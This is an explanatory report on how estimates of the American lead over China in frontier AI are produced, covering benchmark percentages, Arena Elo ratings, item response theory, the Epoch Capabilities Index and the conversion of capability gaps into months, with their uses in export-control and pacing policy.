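# How a lead in frontier AI is measured, and why the measures are ambiguous for policy

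## What a lead in AI is and why policy relies on it

A lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is the distance between the country or company with the most capable AI systems and one that is behind it. Governments, companies and research groups publish estimates of that distance, usually in months, and American policy towards China relies heavily on them. Estimates for a single system can differ by a factor of four. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its model DeepSeek V4 Pro. On DeepSeek's own test results, it was about as capable as American models that were two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), ran its own tests that month and found it about as capable as GPT-5, an American model that was eight months old. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), estimates that the model trailed the best models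 in reasoning by roughly three to six months.

The three figures can differ without anyone having made a mistake, because they measure slightly different things. Much of the difficulty in measuring a lead comes from giving a figure without saying what it measures.

### The basic terms

These comparisons are mostly about general-purpose models, which read and write text and computer code and can carry out long tasks on a computer. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date. What a model does depends on its parameters, or weights, which are a long list of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. The model predicts the next token, or word fragment, across an enormous body of writing, and the developer corrects the numbers after each error. Further rounds of training use worked examples and rewards for success. Inference is running the finished model on a task. DeepSeek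 V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, and its training text contained 33 trillion tokens.

Training and inference both take computing power, or compute, which people in the field measure by operations performed, chips owned or money spent. *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling compute "arguably the single biggest driver of AI progress".

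Algorithms, the procedures by which a developer trains and runs a model, matter too, because a better procedure gets the same result from less compute. In the standard design, the compute needed to read a text rises with the square of its length, since the model relates every token to every earlier one. DeepSeek's engineers designed V4 to compress the earlier text before using it. During inference with a million tokens, V4 Pro needs 27% of the operations per token that its smaller predecessor needed. For training, the engineers adopted a different optimizer, the rule for adjusting the model's parameters. They chose one named Muon because it reaches a good result faster. Improvements like this raise compute efficiency, the amount of capability that a developer gets from a given amount of training compute.

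A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. CAISI tested V4 on nine benchmarks, including competition mathematics, research-level science problems and a set of 285 hacking puzzles. It could run the model on its choice of cloud servers because V4 is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run its trained parameters. The leading American models are mostly closed, so the developer keeps the weights and sells access. The difference matters for a lead because an open-weight release gives everyone the same capability at once, including the developer's rivals at home and abroad.

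### Between whom, in what, and when

In January 2026 President Trump said that the United States was leading China in AI "by a lot". PolitiFact checked the claim and found an American advantage in chips, strong Chinese competition in workforce and electricity generation, and a gap of only months overall. The claim could not be judged simply true or false because Trump did not specify what the lead was in. A usable statement about a lead includes two parties, a quantity and a date.

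In most of these figures, "China" means whichever Chinese developer has the best public model at the time, and that developer keeps changing. DeepSeek's V4 was the strongest Chinese model that CAISI had tested by May 2026. By July, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI had passed one from another Chinese company, Z.ai, on hacking tasks. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) argues that the American frontier is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of Chinese companies, including a food-delivery firm, make competitive models. If Gul is right, the gap between the best American company and any one Chinese company is a poor measure of the American lead over China. CAISI also compares only publicly released models, so a system that a company keeps for internal use does not count towards its country's lead.

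Some comparisons are between types of models rather than countries. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking skills. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), AISI found that V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four to seven months before them, a narrower gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. This is not a measure of the gap between China and the United States, even though both open models are Chinese and the closed ones are American. If an American company published the weights of a strong model, the gap between open and closed models would shrink without China catching up.

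A lead figure from July 2026 was out of date by the autumn. Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world that month. By mid-September it was ninth, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI, China closes the technology* (2026).

### Outputs, inputs and time

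A lead in outputs, meaning what the models can do, depends on which output the tester picks. Kimi K3 ranked third overall in July, but the same month *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind the best American models at hacking. One benchmark tests models on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most serious result is to make the target run code of the attacker's choosing, which Kimi K3 managed for none of the flaws and the strongest models managed for 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models got to 28.5.

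Some officials focus on a different output. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, said in September 2025 that in the race with China "the metric is market share", meaning the share of the world's AI use that runs on American chips, models and applications. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) adds that nobody can easily calculate this share, least of all for Chinese products. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry whom Ostrovsky interviewed, would look at revenue instead. Alibaba's whole cloud division, for which AI models are a sideline, was taking in $22 billion a year in September 2025, and OpenAI alone passed $20 billion about two months later. A country could well have more capable models than its rival but fewer people using them.

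A lead in inputs is a lead in what goes into making models. In a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Imbrie, Kania and Laskai list hardware, data and algorithms as the building blocks, which researchers and money make possible. They warn that no single formula combines these to show who is ahead. Who appears to lead depends heavily on which inputs are counted. In *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), the security firm Recorded Future examined funding, regulation, talent, adoption, model performance and compute, and concluded that China trailed or had no clear lead in each. Ostrovsky also counts energy, where China is plainly ahead, having produced more than the United States every year since 2010.

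Even a single input can be measured in ways that give very different figures. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, told a Harvard audience in October 2026 that China makes about 4% as many AI chips as the American company Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40%, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). The lower figure reflects what China can manufacture, and the higher one what its developers can use. The higher figure is probably the better guide for forecasting the next Chinese model, but both are useful for judging what would happen if smuggling stopped.

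People state leads in both outputs and inputs in months or years. For models, the lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching the same level. Ostrovsky cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average. The unit is popular because anyone can understand it and a government can compare it with the length of a safety test or a treaty negotiation. But using it assumes that the follower passes through the same levels as the leader. In an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Sullivan describes the long-standing American belief that China was running the same race a few steps behind, and presents it as an assumption that policy rested on, not as an established fact. There is some reason to doubt it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that China's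 main plan for AI is about using the technology across industries and does not mention human-level AI. A lag in months still describes how far apart the models are on a given set of tests, but it does not show that both governments are pursuing the same goal.

### How the lead became an aim of policy

Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council announced the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. On 16 September 2022, Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, told a technology summit that export controls had until then followed a "sliding scale", on which the United States needed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors. He said this was no longer enough and that the country must now keep "as large of a lead as possible".

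Sullivan said this of foundational technologies "such as advanced logic and memory chips". AI appears elsewhere in the speech, in a list of important computing technologies, but the famous phrase sets a goal for an input to AI, not for AI models. The administration connected the two through policy. In October 2022 it restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, and according to Transformer, it settled on a strategy of using chips as a chokepoint to keep China from reaching human-level AI first.

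The change of wording also changed what officials needed to know. They had to measure the lead under the old rule, because a lead of three generations was one more than the rule required. Under the new rule, a larger lead is always better, so its size matters mainly as a check on whether the controls are working.

Under President Trump, estimates of the lead in months became part of the policy argument. In June 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said at a conference in Washington that China was "maybe" three to six months behind in AI, not years. Later that day the White House explained that he meant models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind, according to *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled* (Alper, 2025). The White House's estimate of the lead in chips, an input to AI, was therefore about four times its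 estimate of the lead in models, an output. A month earlier, Recorded Future had published the same range for models, based on public ratings. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan gave CAISI the task of assessing American and foreign systems and, in the words of its parent agency, NIST, "the state of international AI competition".

Most policy aims to extend the lead. Two administrations have pursued that aim with nearly opposite measures because they had different quantities in mind. Selling advanced chips to China shrinks a lead in capability but may enlarge a lead in market share. Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to do without them. According to a think-tank estimate that Ostrovsky cites, export rules that the Trump administration announced in January 2026 could let Chinese companies buy 890,000 of Nvidia's H200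 chips, more than twice what Chinese manufacturers were expected to make that year.

The wish to extend a lead also serves as an argument against regulation. Sacks warned in the 2025 speech that tight rules could stifle American AI. A year later, out of office, Sacks put the lead at six to nine months, three months more than before, but still argued that an approval agency for AI could make the US lose the race because "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. Companies and investors have made the same argument. In 2024 a website funded in part by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests before release would "let China take the lead on AI".

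The worry may still be correct, but fear of a rival is a poor way to measure its capabilities. Recorded Future compares the present with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American leaders had bad data on the number of Soviet missiles and believed the Soviet Union was ahead. Reliable figures came only with satellite photographs, around 1961. President Johnson said in 1967 that the United States had been building things it did not need.

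A leader can also give up part of its lead in exchange for time to work on safety, security or an agreement with the follower. The usual way is pacing, which means developing AI more slowly than one could. In a talk in October 2026, Sullivan, who in 2022 had wanted the largest possible lead in chips, put the American lead in frontier AI at about six months and warned of a "race to the bottom" in which neither the United States nor China takes the steps that safety requires. Sullivan did not think China was ready for an agreement on pacing, but expected some kind of diplomacy to come.

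The size of a lead matters to a policy that would use the lead to make time for safety work, in a way that it doesn't to one that aims only to extend it. Suppose the leader pauses development for three months to test and secure its systems while the follower continues at its old pace. A leader that was eight months ahead would still be five months ahead, but one that was two months ahead would be a month behind.

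## How test results become a single capability score

To compare models, testers turn each model's right and wrong answers on a benchmark into a single number. They usually average the results and quote the gap between models as a percentage, ask people to vote between models' answers and calculate ratings from the votes, or estimate an underlying ability that would explain the results. These methods can give very different results for the same period. In early 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the news company Bloomberg, put the best Chinese models about 15% behind the best American ones, while Stanford University put the gap at 2.7% in March.

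### Percentages of a benchmark score

Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of the US lead over China in AI fell to 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. In October the firm reported 3%, a figure based on two scores from the LiveBench benchmark, as 14ymedio's *China redujo "drásticamente" la ventaja de EE UU en IA* (2026) explains. LiveBench covers mathematics, coding, reasoning, data analysis and language, and a program marks the answers against known solutions. In September Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first with 83.4 out of 100, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked sixth with 81.1.

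The difference is 2.3 points. That is 2.8% of either score, which rounds to 3%, so Bloomberg Intelligence's figure was evidently a relative difference, not a gap in percentage points. DeepSeek looks worse if one counts failures, because it lost 18.9 points to Claude's 16.6, or 14% more. Someone who wants to leave a model working unattended might reasonably care more about the 14%.

The Next Web did not publish the scores behind the June figure and described it only as a gap on "top AI benchmarks". If Bloomberg Intelligence did the same division in June, and the best American model scored about 80, the 6% gap was roughly five points.

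A benchmark score has a real zero, since a model can get every question wrong, but the percentage gap between two models still depends on which questions the test contains. Suppose LiveBench were doubled in length by adding easy questions that both models got right. The scores would become 91.7 and 90.6, and the gap would drop from 2.8% to 1.3% although neither model had changed.

Epoch AI's *LiveBench* page explains that each release of the benchmark has a fixed set of tasks, which the designers refresh between releases. Two models tested on the same release have therefore taken the same test. The fall in the lead from 15% to 3% over most of a year is less secure, because new questions could account for some of it. Like most such comparisons, this one counts only the best model from each country. 14ymedio notes that just three Chinese companies had a model in LiveBench's top 15 in September.

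### Ratings from human votes

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) quotes Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% and Stanford's 2.7% as evidence of the same trend, but the two figures measure different things. Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, took its figure from the website Arena, where visitors type in a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into ratings similar to chess Elo ratings. In March 2026 the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a rating of 1,503, which was 2.7% higher than the 1,464 of the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview.

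In an Elo system, the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side will beat the other. If the stronger model is *d* points ahead, the probability that a voter prefers it, leaving ties aside, is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Two models with equal ratings each have a predicted 50% chance of winning a vote, and a model with a 400-point lead is predicted to win at odds of ten to one. Arena chooses the ratings whose predictions best fit all the votes. Stanford HAI used a version of the ratings with "style control", which tries to remove the advantage a model gets from the length and formatting of its answers.

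For Claude and Dola-Seed, *d* is 39. Dividing by 400 gives 0.0975, and 10 to the power of −0.0975 is about 0.80. The probability that a voter comparing the two would prefer Claude, the American model, is therefore 1/1.80, or about 56%.

Stanford HAI instead divided the 39 points by the lower rating, 1,464, to get 2.7%. That percentage depends on the level of the ratings, which is a convention because the formula uses only the difference between them. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the two models would have 2,503 and 2,464 and the gap would be 1.6%, but voters would still prefer Claude 56% of the time. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points, the gap would be 8.4%. Percentage differences in temperature have the same problem. In Celsius, 20 degrees is 100% more than 10 degrees, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50, a difference of 36%.

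The same gap between two ratings gives a different percentage depending on which rating it is divided by. Stanford HAI puts the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model at 3.3% in its summary and 3.4% in the chapter. Both figures describe a 49-point gap, apparently divided by the higher rating in the summary and by the lower rating in the chapter.

Win rates avoid these problems and make it easier to see how the field has changed. In early 2023 OpenAI's best model was 205 points ahead of Google's, so voters would have preferred it about 76% of the time. In February 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 5 points behind the American leader, so voters would have preferred each about half the time. Stanford HAI concluded that the gap between the two countries had "effectively closed" by March 2026. A 56% win rate is a small advantage, so the conclusion fairly describes what voters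 preferred.

Arena ratings measure what voters prefer better than they measure what models can do. A voter may not be able to tell which of two long proofs is correct, and if most visitors ask for things that both models do well, their votes will barely separate the models. Stanford HAI cites a 2025 analysis by Singh and colleagues, which found that developers could test variants of a model privately and that training on Arena-style data improved results on Arena-derived tests. Part of a model's rating may therefore reflect tuning to Arena voters' preferences. In July 2026, one Arena ranking put Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ahead of every American model, according to Fortune (2026). The same month, British and American government testers found it far behind at hacking.

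### Estimating an ability nobody can observe

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long ago with school examinations. Two pupils who sit different papers can't be compared by their marks alone, because one paper may be harder. Item response theory, or IRT, deals with this by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In the simplest version, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

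p = σ(θ − δ),

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the question's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This function turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance, and each extra unit of ability multiplies its odds of success by about 2.7.

The table shows how two hypothetical models, A with an ability of 2 and B with an ability of 1, would do on three sets of questions.

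| Difficulty of the questions (δ) | Model A (θ = 2) | Model B (θ = 1) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (very easy) | 99.3% | 98.2% | 1.1 |
| 1 (well matched) | 73.1% | 50.0% | 23.1 |
| 6 (very hard) | 1.8% | 0.7% | 1.1 |

The difference in ability is one unit in every row, but the difference in scores ranges from 1 point to 23.

Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties beforehand, so a computer searches for the values that best fit the models' answers. If only strong models get a question right, its estimated difficulty goes up, and a model that gets many such questions right receives a higher estimated ability. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) describes a common extension that multiplies θ − δ by a discrimination parameter for each question. The lower a question's discrimination, the less sharply it separates strong models from weak ones and the more the result depends on chance.

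The formula is the same as the Elo formula except for the size of the unit, with the model as one player and the question as its opponent. One unit of ability is worth about 174 Elo points. Arena's 39 points would therefore be a little over a fifth of a unit, though Arena measures how well models win votes rather than how well they solve problems.

The first row of the table shows saturation, which happens when models score so high on a test that their scores no longer distinguish them. A large difference in ability then shows up as a gap of about one point. Saturation can come quickly. Stanford HAI reports that the best models gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions meant to be hard for AI.

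Errors in a test can lower the ceiling further, because a model can't reliably get a question right if the answer key is wrong. Stanford HAI reports invalid-question rates of 2% to 42% across nine popular benchmarks. But its chart's axis is labeled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be faulty. If the figures measure that, the error rate across a whole test could be far lower than 42%.

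Saturation also affects what Bloomberg Intelligence's figures mean. The inverse logistic function converts the LiveBench scores of 83.4 for Claude and 81.1 for DeepSeek's model into abilities about 0.16 units apart. On a harder test where DeepSeek's model scored 50, the same difference in ability would give Claude 54, and the reported gap would be 7% or 8% instead of 3%. So some of the apparent narrowing probably comes from both countries' models approaching the test's maximum score.

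The way scores relate to ability is unlikely to explain most of the narrowing. If the best American model scored 75 at the start of the year and the best Chinese model scored 15% less, or about 64, they were about 0.5 units apart in ability. That distance would then have shrunk by about 70% by September, while the percentage gap between their scores shrank by about 80%.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins different tests

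No single benchmark can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026, because a test hard enough for the new model would leave the old one near zero. Testers also rarely run every model on every test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for combining results from different tests into a single score. Epoch AI uses this method to calculate its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates regularly.

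Their method is similar to IRT but treats a whole benchmark as the unit instead of a single question. The score of a model on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because models go from failing nearly everything to passing nearly everything over a short range of capability. One that mixes easy and hard tasks has a shallow slope.

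An invented example shows how the joining works. An older model scored 88% on an easy test and 50% on a medium one. A newer model scored 88% on the medium test and 50% on a hard one. For simplicity, every test has a slope of 1, and the easy test has a difficulty of 0. Since σ(2) is 88%, the older model has a capability of 2. It scored 50% on the medium test, so that test also has a difficulty of 2. The newer model scored 88% on the medium test, so its capability is 4, and its 50% on the hard test means that test has a difficulty of 4. The formula then predicts that the older model would score about 12% on the hard test, which it never took.

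In this example, the estimated distance between the models depends entirely on the medium test, because it is the only one that both models took. If its true slope were 0.5 instead of 1, a score of 88% would mean the newer model was 4 units above the test's difficulty rather than 2, and the estimated distance between the models would double.

The real calculation uses more overlapping results. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. A computer then adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the actual ones. The fit did not use dates or training compute.

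The units of the resulting scale are arbitrary, as they are for Elo. One can add a constant to every capability and difficulty, or stretch the whole scale and flatten the slopes to match, without changing the predictions. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving an old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. A different reference benchmark would change the ratio between these scores, so they don't show that GPT-5 is 66% more capable. The published ECI uses another scale, which Epoch AI chose to make the numbers easier to interpret.

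Ho and colleagues offer two ways to interpret differences on the scale. The first is to compare them with a familiar improvement, such as the 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5. OpenAI's o1-mini, at 2.16, is about halfway between those two models. The second is to relate capability to the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Capability accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length, and according to the paper's formula, a lead of 0.1 units corresponds to tasks about 45% longer.

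This method assumes that a single number can describe what a model can do. Ho and colleagues say that it can't, but defend the assumption because it is simple and works reasonably well. The prediction errors are systematic. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a benchmark of software repairs, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on one that involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Two models with equal scores on the index may therefore be good at different things.

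The method is also least certain at the top of the scale, where a lead is measured. Few models have done well on the newest and hardest benchmarks, so there is little evidence of how difficult they are. Ho and colleagues think their estimates of that difficulty are somewhat too high.

### Whether item response theory suits AI models

*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, July 2026) raised a more basic objection. Statisticians developed the standard IRT software for human examinations, in which many people answer a modest number of questions and their abilities usually form something like a bell curve. AI testing typically involves few models and many questions, and the models' abilities may bunch together or form several separate groups.

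Jiang and colleagues used simulated tests to check whether four estimation methods could recover known question difficulties and model abilities. They took realistic values from six widely used benchmarks, generated artificial answers from them, and tested the methods under 18,000 conditions. The older methods sometimes could not handle the size of the benchmarks at all. The faster methods could, but their estimates of the questions' properties and their rankings of the models were unreliable when there were few models or the distribution of abilities was unusual.

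The objection applies most directly to scores estimated from individual questions. The ECI avoids part of it, since it uses whole benchmarks and has far more models than benchmarks. Ho and colleagues also fitted their curve by least squares, which was not among the four methods in the simulations. But frontier models are few by definition and many are closely related, so the problem may still affect the ECI.

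Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to the objection, but other work is relevant to parts of it. The difficulty with large benchmarks looks solvable. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), which came out two months before the critique, presents an estimation method up to 200 times faster than competing methods and applies it to results from 2,211 models. However, those results came from a 2024 public leaderboard of open models, and nobody can assemble thousands of frontier models.

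Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, accepts the warning about small samples and applies it to linking scores across tests. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In ordinary percentages, a 10-point gap on MMLU became about 13 points on MMLU-Pro. On the logistic scale that IRT uses, gaps stayed almost the same size. This mildly supports the ECI, which uses the same kind of curve. With only six models, though, the data are also compatible with those gaps shrinking by a fifth or growing by a sixth. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% distortion would require about 23 to 31 models with scores on both tests.

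The practical case for IRT has also grown stronger since the critique. In August 2026, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reported that 1% to 3% of a set of more than 5,000 safety questions were enough to predict how 192 models performed on the full set. Using fewer questions makes tests cheaper to run. But estimating a lead requires measuring the gap between the best two models, which is harder than predicting the overall scores of 192 very different ones.

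## How a difference in capability becomes a number of months

The difference between two capability scores is measured in points, and converting it to months requires dates from either the past or the future. The backward lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. The forward lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Most published figures are backward lags. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a forward lag is a forecast, which depends on assumptions about the follower's compute, talent and rate of improvement.

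A backward lag can be calculated from past scores and release dates alone. But a leader considering a pause needs to know the forward lag, which is how long the follower would take to catch up if the leader stopped at its current capability. Subtracting a three-month pause from an eight-month backward lag gives a correct remaining lead of five months only if the follower makes the same progress as fast as the leader did.

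### Reading a lag from irregular releases

Developers release models every few weeks or months, so the best score rises in jumps and the follower's score almost never equals one of the leader's. In an invented example, the leader releases models that score 100 on 1 January, 110 on 1 July and 125 on 1 December. The follower gains 12 points a year and releases a model that scores 108 on 1 December.

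One way to estimate when the leader reached the follower's score of 108 is to find the weakest leader model that beats it. That is the July model, so the lag is at least 5 months. It could be longer because the leader may have been able to build a model that scored 108 well before July. Another way is to find the strongest leader model that the follower has beaten, which is the January model. The lag is then at most 11 months, because the leader's best model in January was 8 points short of 108.

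Interpolation assumes that the leader progressed steadily between those two releases. A score of 108 is 80% of the way from 100 to 110, so the leader would have passed it 4.8 months after 1 January, which gives a lag of 6.2 months. A trend line uses all the leader's models instead of two. The straight line that best fits the three scores rises about 27 points a year and crosses 108 in early May, which gives a lag of 7 months.

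The forward lag is 17 months, because the follower has 17 points to gain at 12 points a year. It is so much longer than the backward lag because the leader has been improving more than twice as fast as the follower, which the backward lag barely reflects. If the leader's December model had scored 150 instead of 125, the readings of 5, 6.2 and 11 months would have stayed the same, but the forward lag would have grown to three and a half years.

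scaling01 applied these methods to Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026. From the first test results, scaling01 calculated an ECI score of 155.5, which put Kimi K3 between OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released in February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March. The table gives the lags in months beside those of the invented example.

| Way of reading the lag | Invented example | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest leader model above | 5 | 4.4 |
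| Interpolation | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| Nearest leader model below | 11 | 5.3 |
| Fitted trend lines | 7 | 6.1 |
| Forward lag | 17 | 7.7 |

Comparing Kimi K3 with either of its two neighboring models gives a similar number of months because OpenAI released the two only four weeks apart. scaling01 prefers trend lines, which favor neither side and show whether the gap is growing, but concedes they can hide a sudden change in either country's progress.

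To estimate the forward lag, scaling01 asked when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026 and which scaling01 estimated at 161 points. The trend line for all Chinese developers reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, 11 months after that launch, and scaling01 calls this the forward gap. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, 7.7 months of the gap remained. Extending Moonshot's own record instead moves the date to 23 December 2026 and shortens the wait from Kimi K3's release to 5.3 months.

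Small revisions to a model's score can also change the estimated lag. Epoch AI later revised Kimi K3's score to 157.3, which is still between the scores of the same two OpenAI models but shortens the interpolated lag from 5.3 months to 4.9.

All these lags are measured from release dates, but developers have their models before they release them. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview by 24 February, six weeks before the launch. Counting from that date would lengthen the American lead at that level of capability by six weeks, minus the time between the completion and release of the Chinese model that eventually matches it. scaling01 thinks American companies test their models for safety more thoroughly, which could add about a month to the true lead.

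### Why Epoch AI reports both seven months and four

The most widely used estimate of the American lead comes from Epoch AI, which found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. For each day, Epoch AI took the score of the best Chinese model and counted back to the last day on which the best American model scored no higher. It treated scores within 1 point as equal. In the invented example, the last such day is 30 June, so this method is a version of the 5-month reading.

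A lag measured this way grows by one day every day until the follower releases a better model, and then it drops. The maximum of 14 months came just before May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. In December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the lag was about eight months. Averaging over every day evens out these swings. An estimate made on the day a Chinese company launches its best model measures the lag at a low point.

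The rule for ties can greatly change the measured lag when the leader is improving slowly. On Epoch AI's scale, GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and thirteen months later the best American model, an updated GPT-4 Turbo, scored only 127.6. A hypothetical Chinese model that scored 126.0 on 10 May 2024 would have fallen just short of GPT-4, which would put it 14 months behind. But if a difference of less than 1 point counts as a tie, it would have matched every American model before GPT-4 Turbo's April update and been one month behind.

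A similar Epoch AI study found that, from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed one. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, and the leading American ones are closed, so the two studies compare largely the same groups of developers. However, the two figures alone do not show that China almost halved its lag.

The rule for ties explains much of the difference. In the 2026 study, Epoch AI used bootstrapping to account for uncertainty in the scores. It drew many random samples from its benchmark results, recalculated every model's ECI score from each sample, and checked how often the open model beat the closed one. If the open model won in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch AI counted it as having caught up, even if it lost in all the others.

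This rule makes sense for deciding whether one can be confident that the closed model is better, but when used to date a lag, it counts all uncertainty in the follower's favor. Worse data therefore shorten the measured lag, because a new model with few test results has a more uncertain score and ties with more of the models above it. Epoch AI reports that the lag would be six months instead of four if an open model's best-estimate score had to exceed the closed model's.

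The gap in points can be used to check the gap in months. Epoch AI found that the open models were 8 ECI points behind on average, and that the frontier had advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. At that pace, the leader takes 8/14 of a year, or 6.9 months, to gain 8 points. The 90% confidence interval for the gap is 7 to 11 points, or 6 to 9.4 months at the same pace. Six months is at the edge of that range, and four is well outside it.

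Epoch AI's own comparison also supports a longer estimate. The organization describes the 8-point gap as similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Six or seven months is therefore a better estimate than four for how far open-weight models trailed in early 2026, at least on this index.

These studies also do not show that the lag has been shrinking. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged by an average of three months since 2023. Its comparable estimate in 2026 was slightly higher, at four months. Epoch AI says that estimate may be too low for other reasons, including that leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models.

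### When the leader changes pace

The check on Epoch AI's figure used a simple rule:

lag in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points the leader gains in a year.

The same gap in points therefore converts to a different number of months when the leader's pace changes. The table applies the rule to three paces. Epoch AI's trend for models without step-by-step reasoning was 6 points a year from 2023 to early 2025, and its trend for the frontier since then is 14 points a year. The third pace, 29 points a year, is Anthropic's recent trend on its own version of the ECI, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic's index uses a slightly different scale, so the last row is approximate.

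| Leader's pace, in points a year | A gap of 8 points, in months | A lag of 7 months, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 | 3.5 |
| 14 | 6.9 | 8.2 |
| 29 | 3.3 | 16.9 |

If both sides speed up and the follower stays 8 points behind, the lag in months shrinks, so the follower seems to be catching up even though the difference between the models hasn't changed. If the lag in months stays the same while the leader speeds up, the difference between the models grows.

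The second case is easy to miss. Suppose the leader and the follower each gain 14 points a year, and the follower is 7 months, or about 8 points, behind. On 1 January the leader doubles its pace, while the follower's stays the same. By 1 July the gap has grown to 15 points. The backward lag is still 7 months, because the follower has just reached the level the leader passed on 1 December, before it sped up. The forward lag, however, has grown from 7 months to 13.

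Under Ho and colleagues' conversion between capability and task length, an 8-point lead corresponds to completing tasks three or four times as long, and a 15-point lead to tasks roughly ten times as long. A government that watched only the backward lag would see no change in those six months.

### Whether the leader has sped up

Some of the best evidence of a change of pace comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

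The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR found that scores on it were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of doing the analysis gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9. For a fixed gap in points, a speed-up of 1.1 would eventually shorten the lag in months by about a tenth, and one of 2.9 would shorten it by almost two-thirds. Outsiders can do little to narrow this range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

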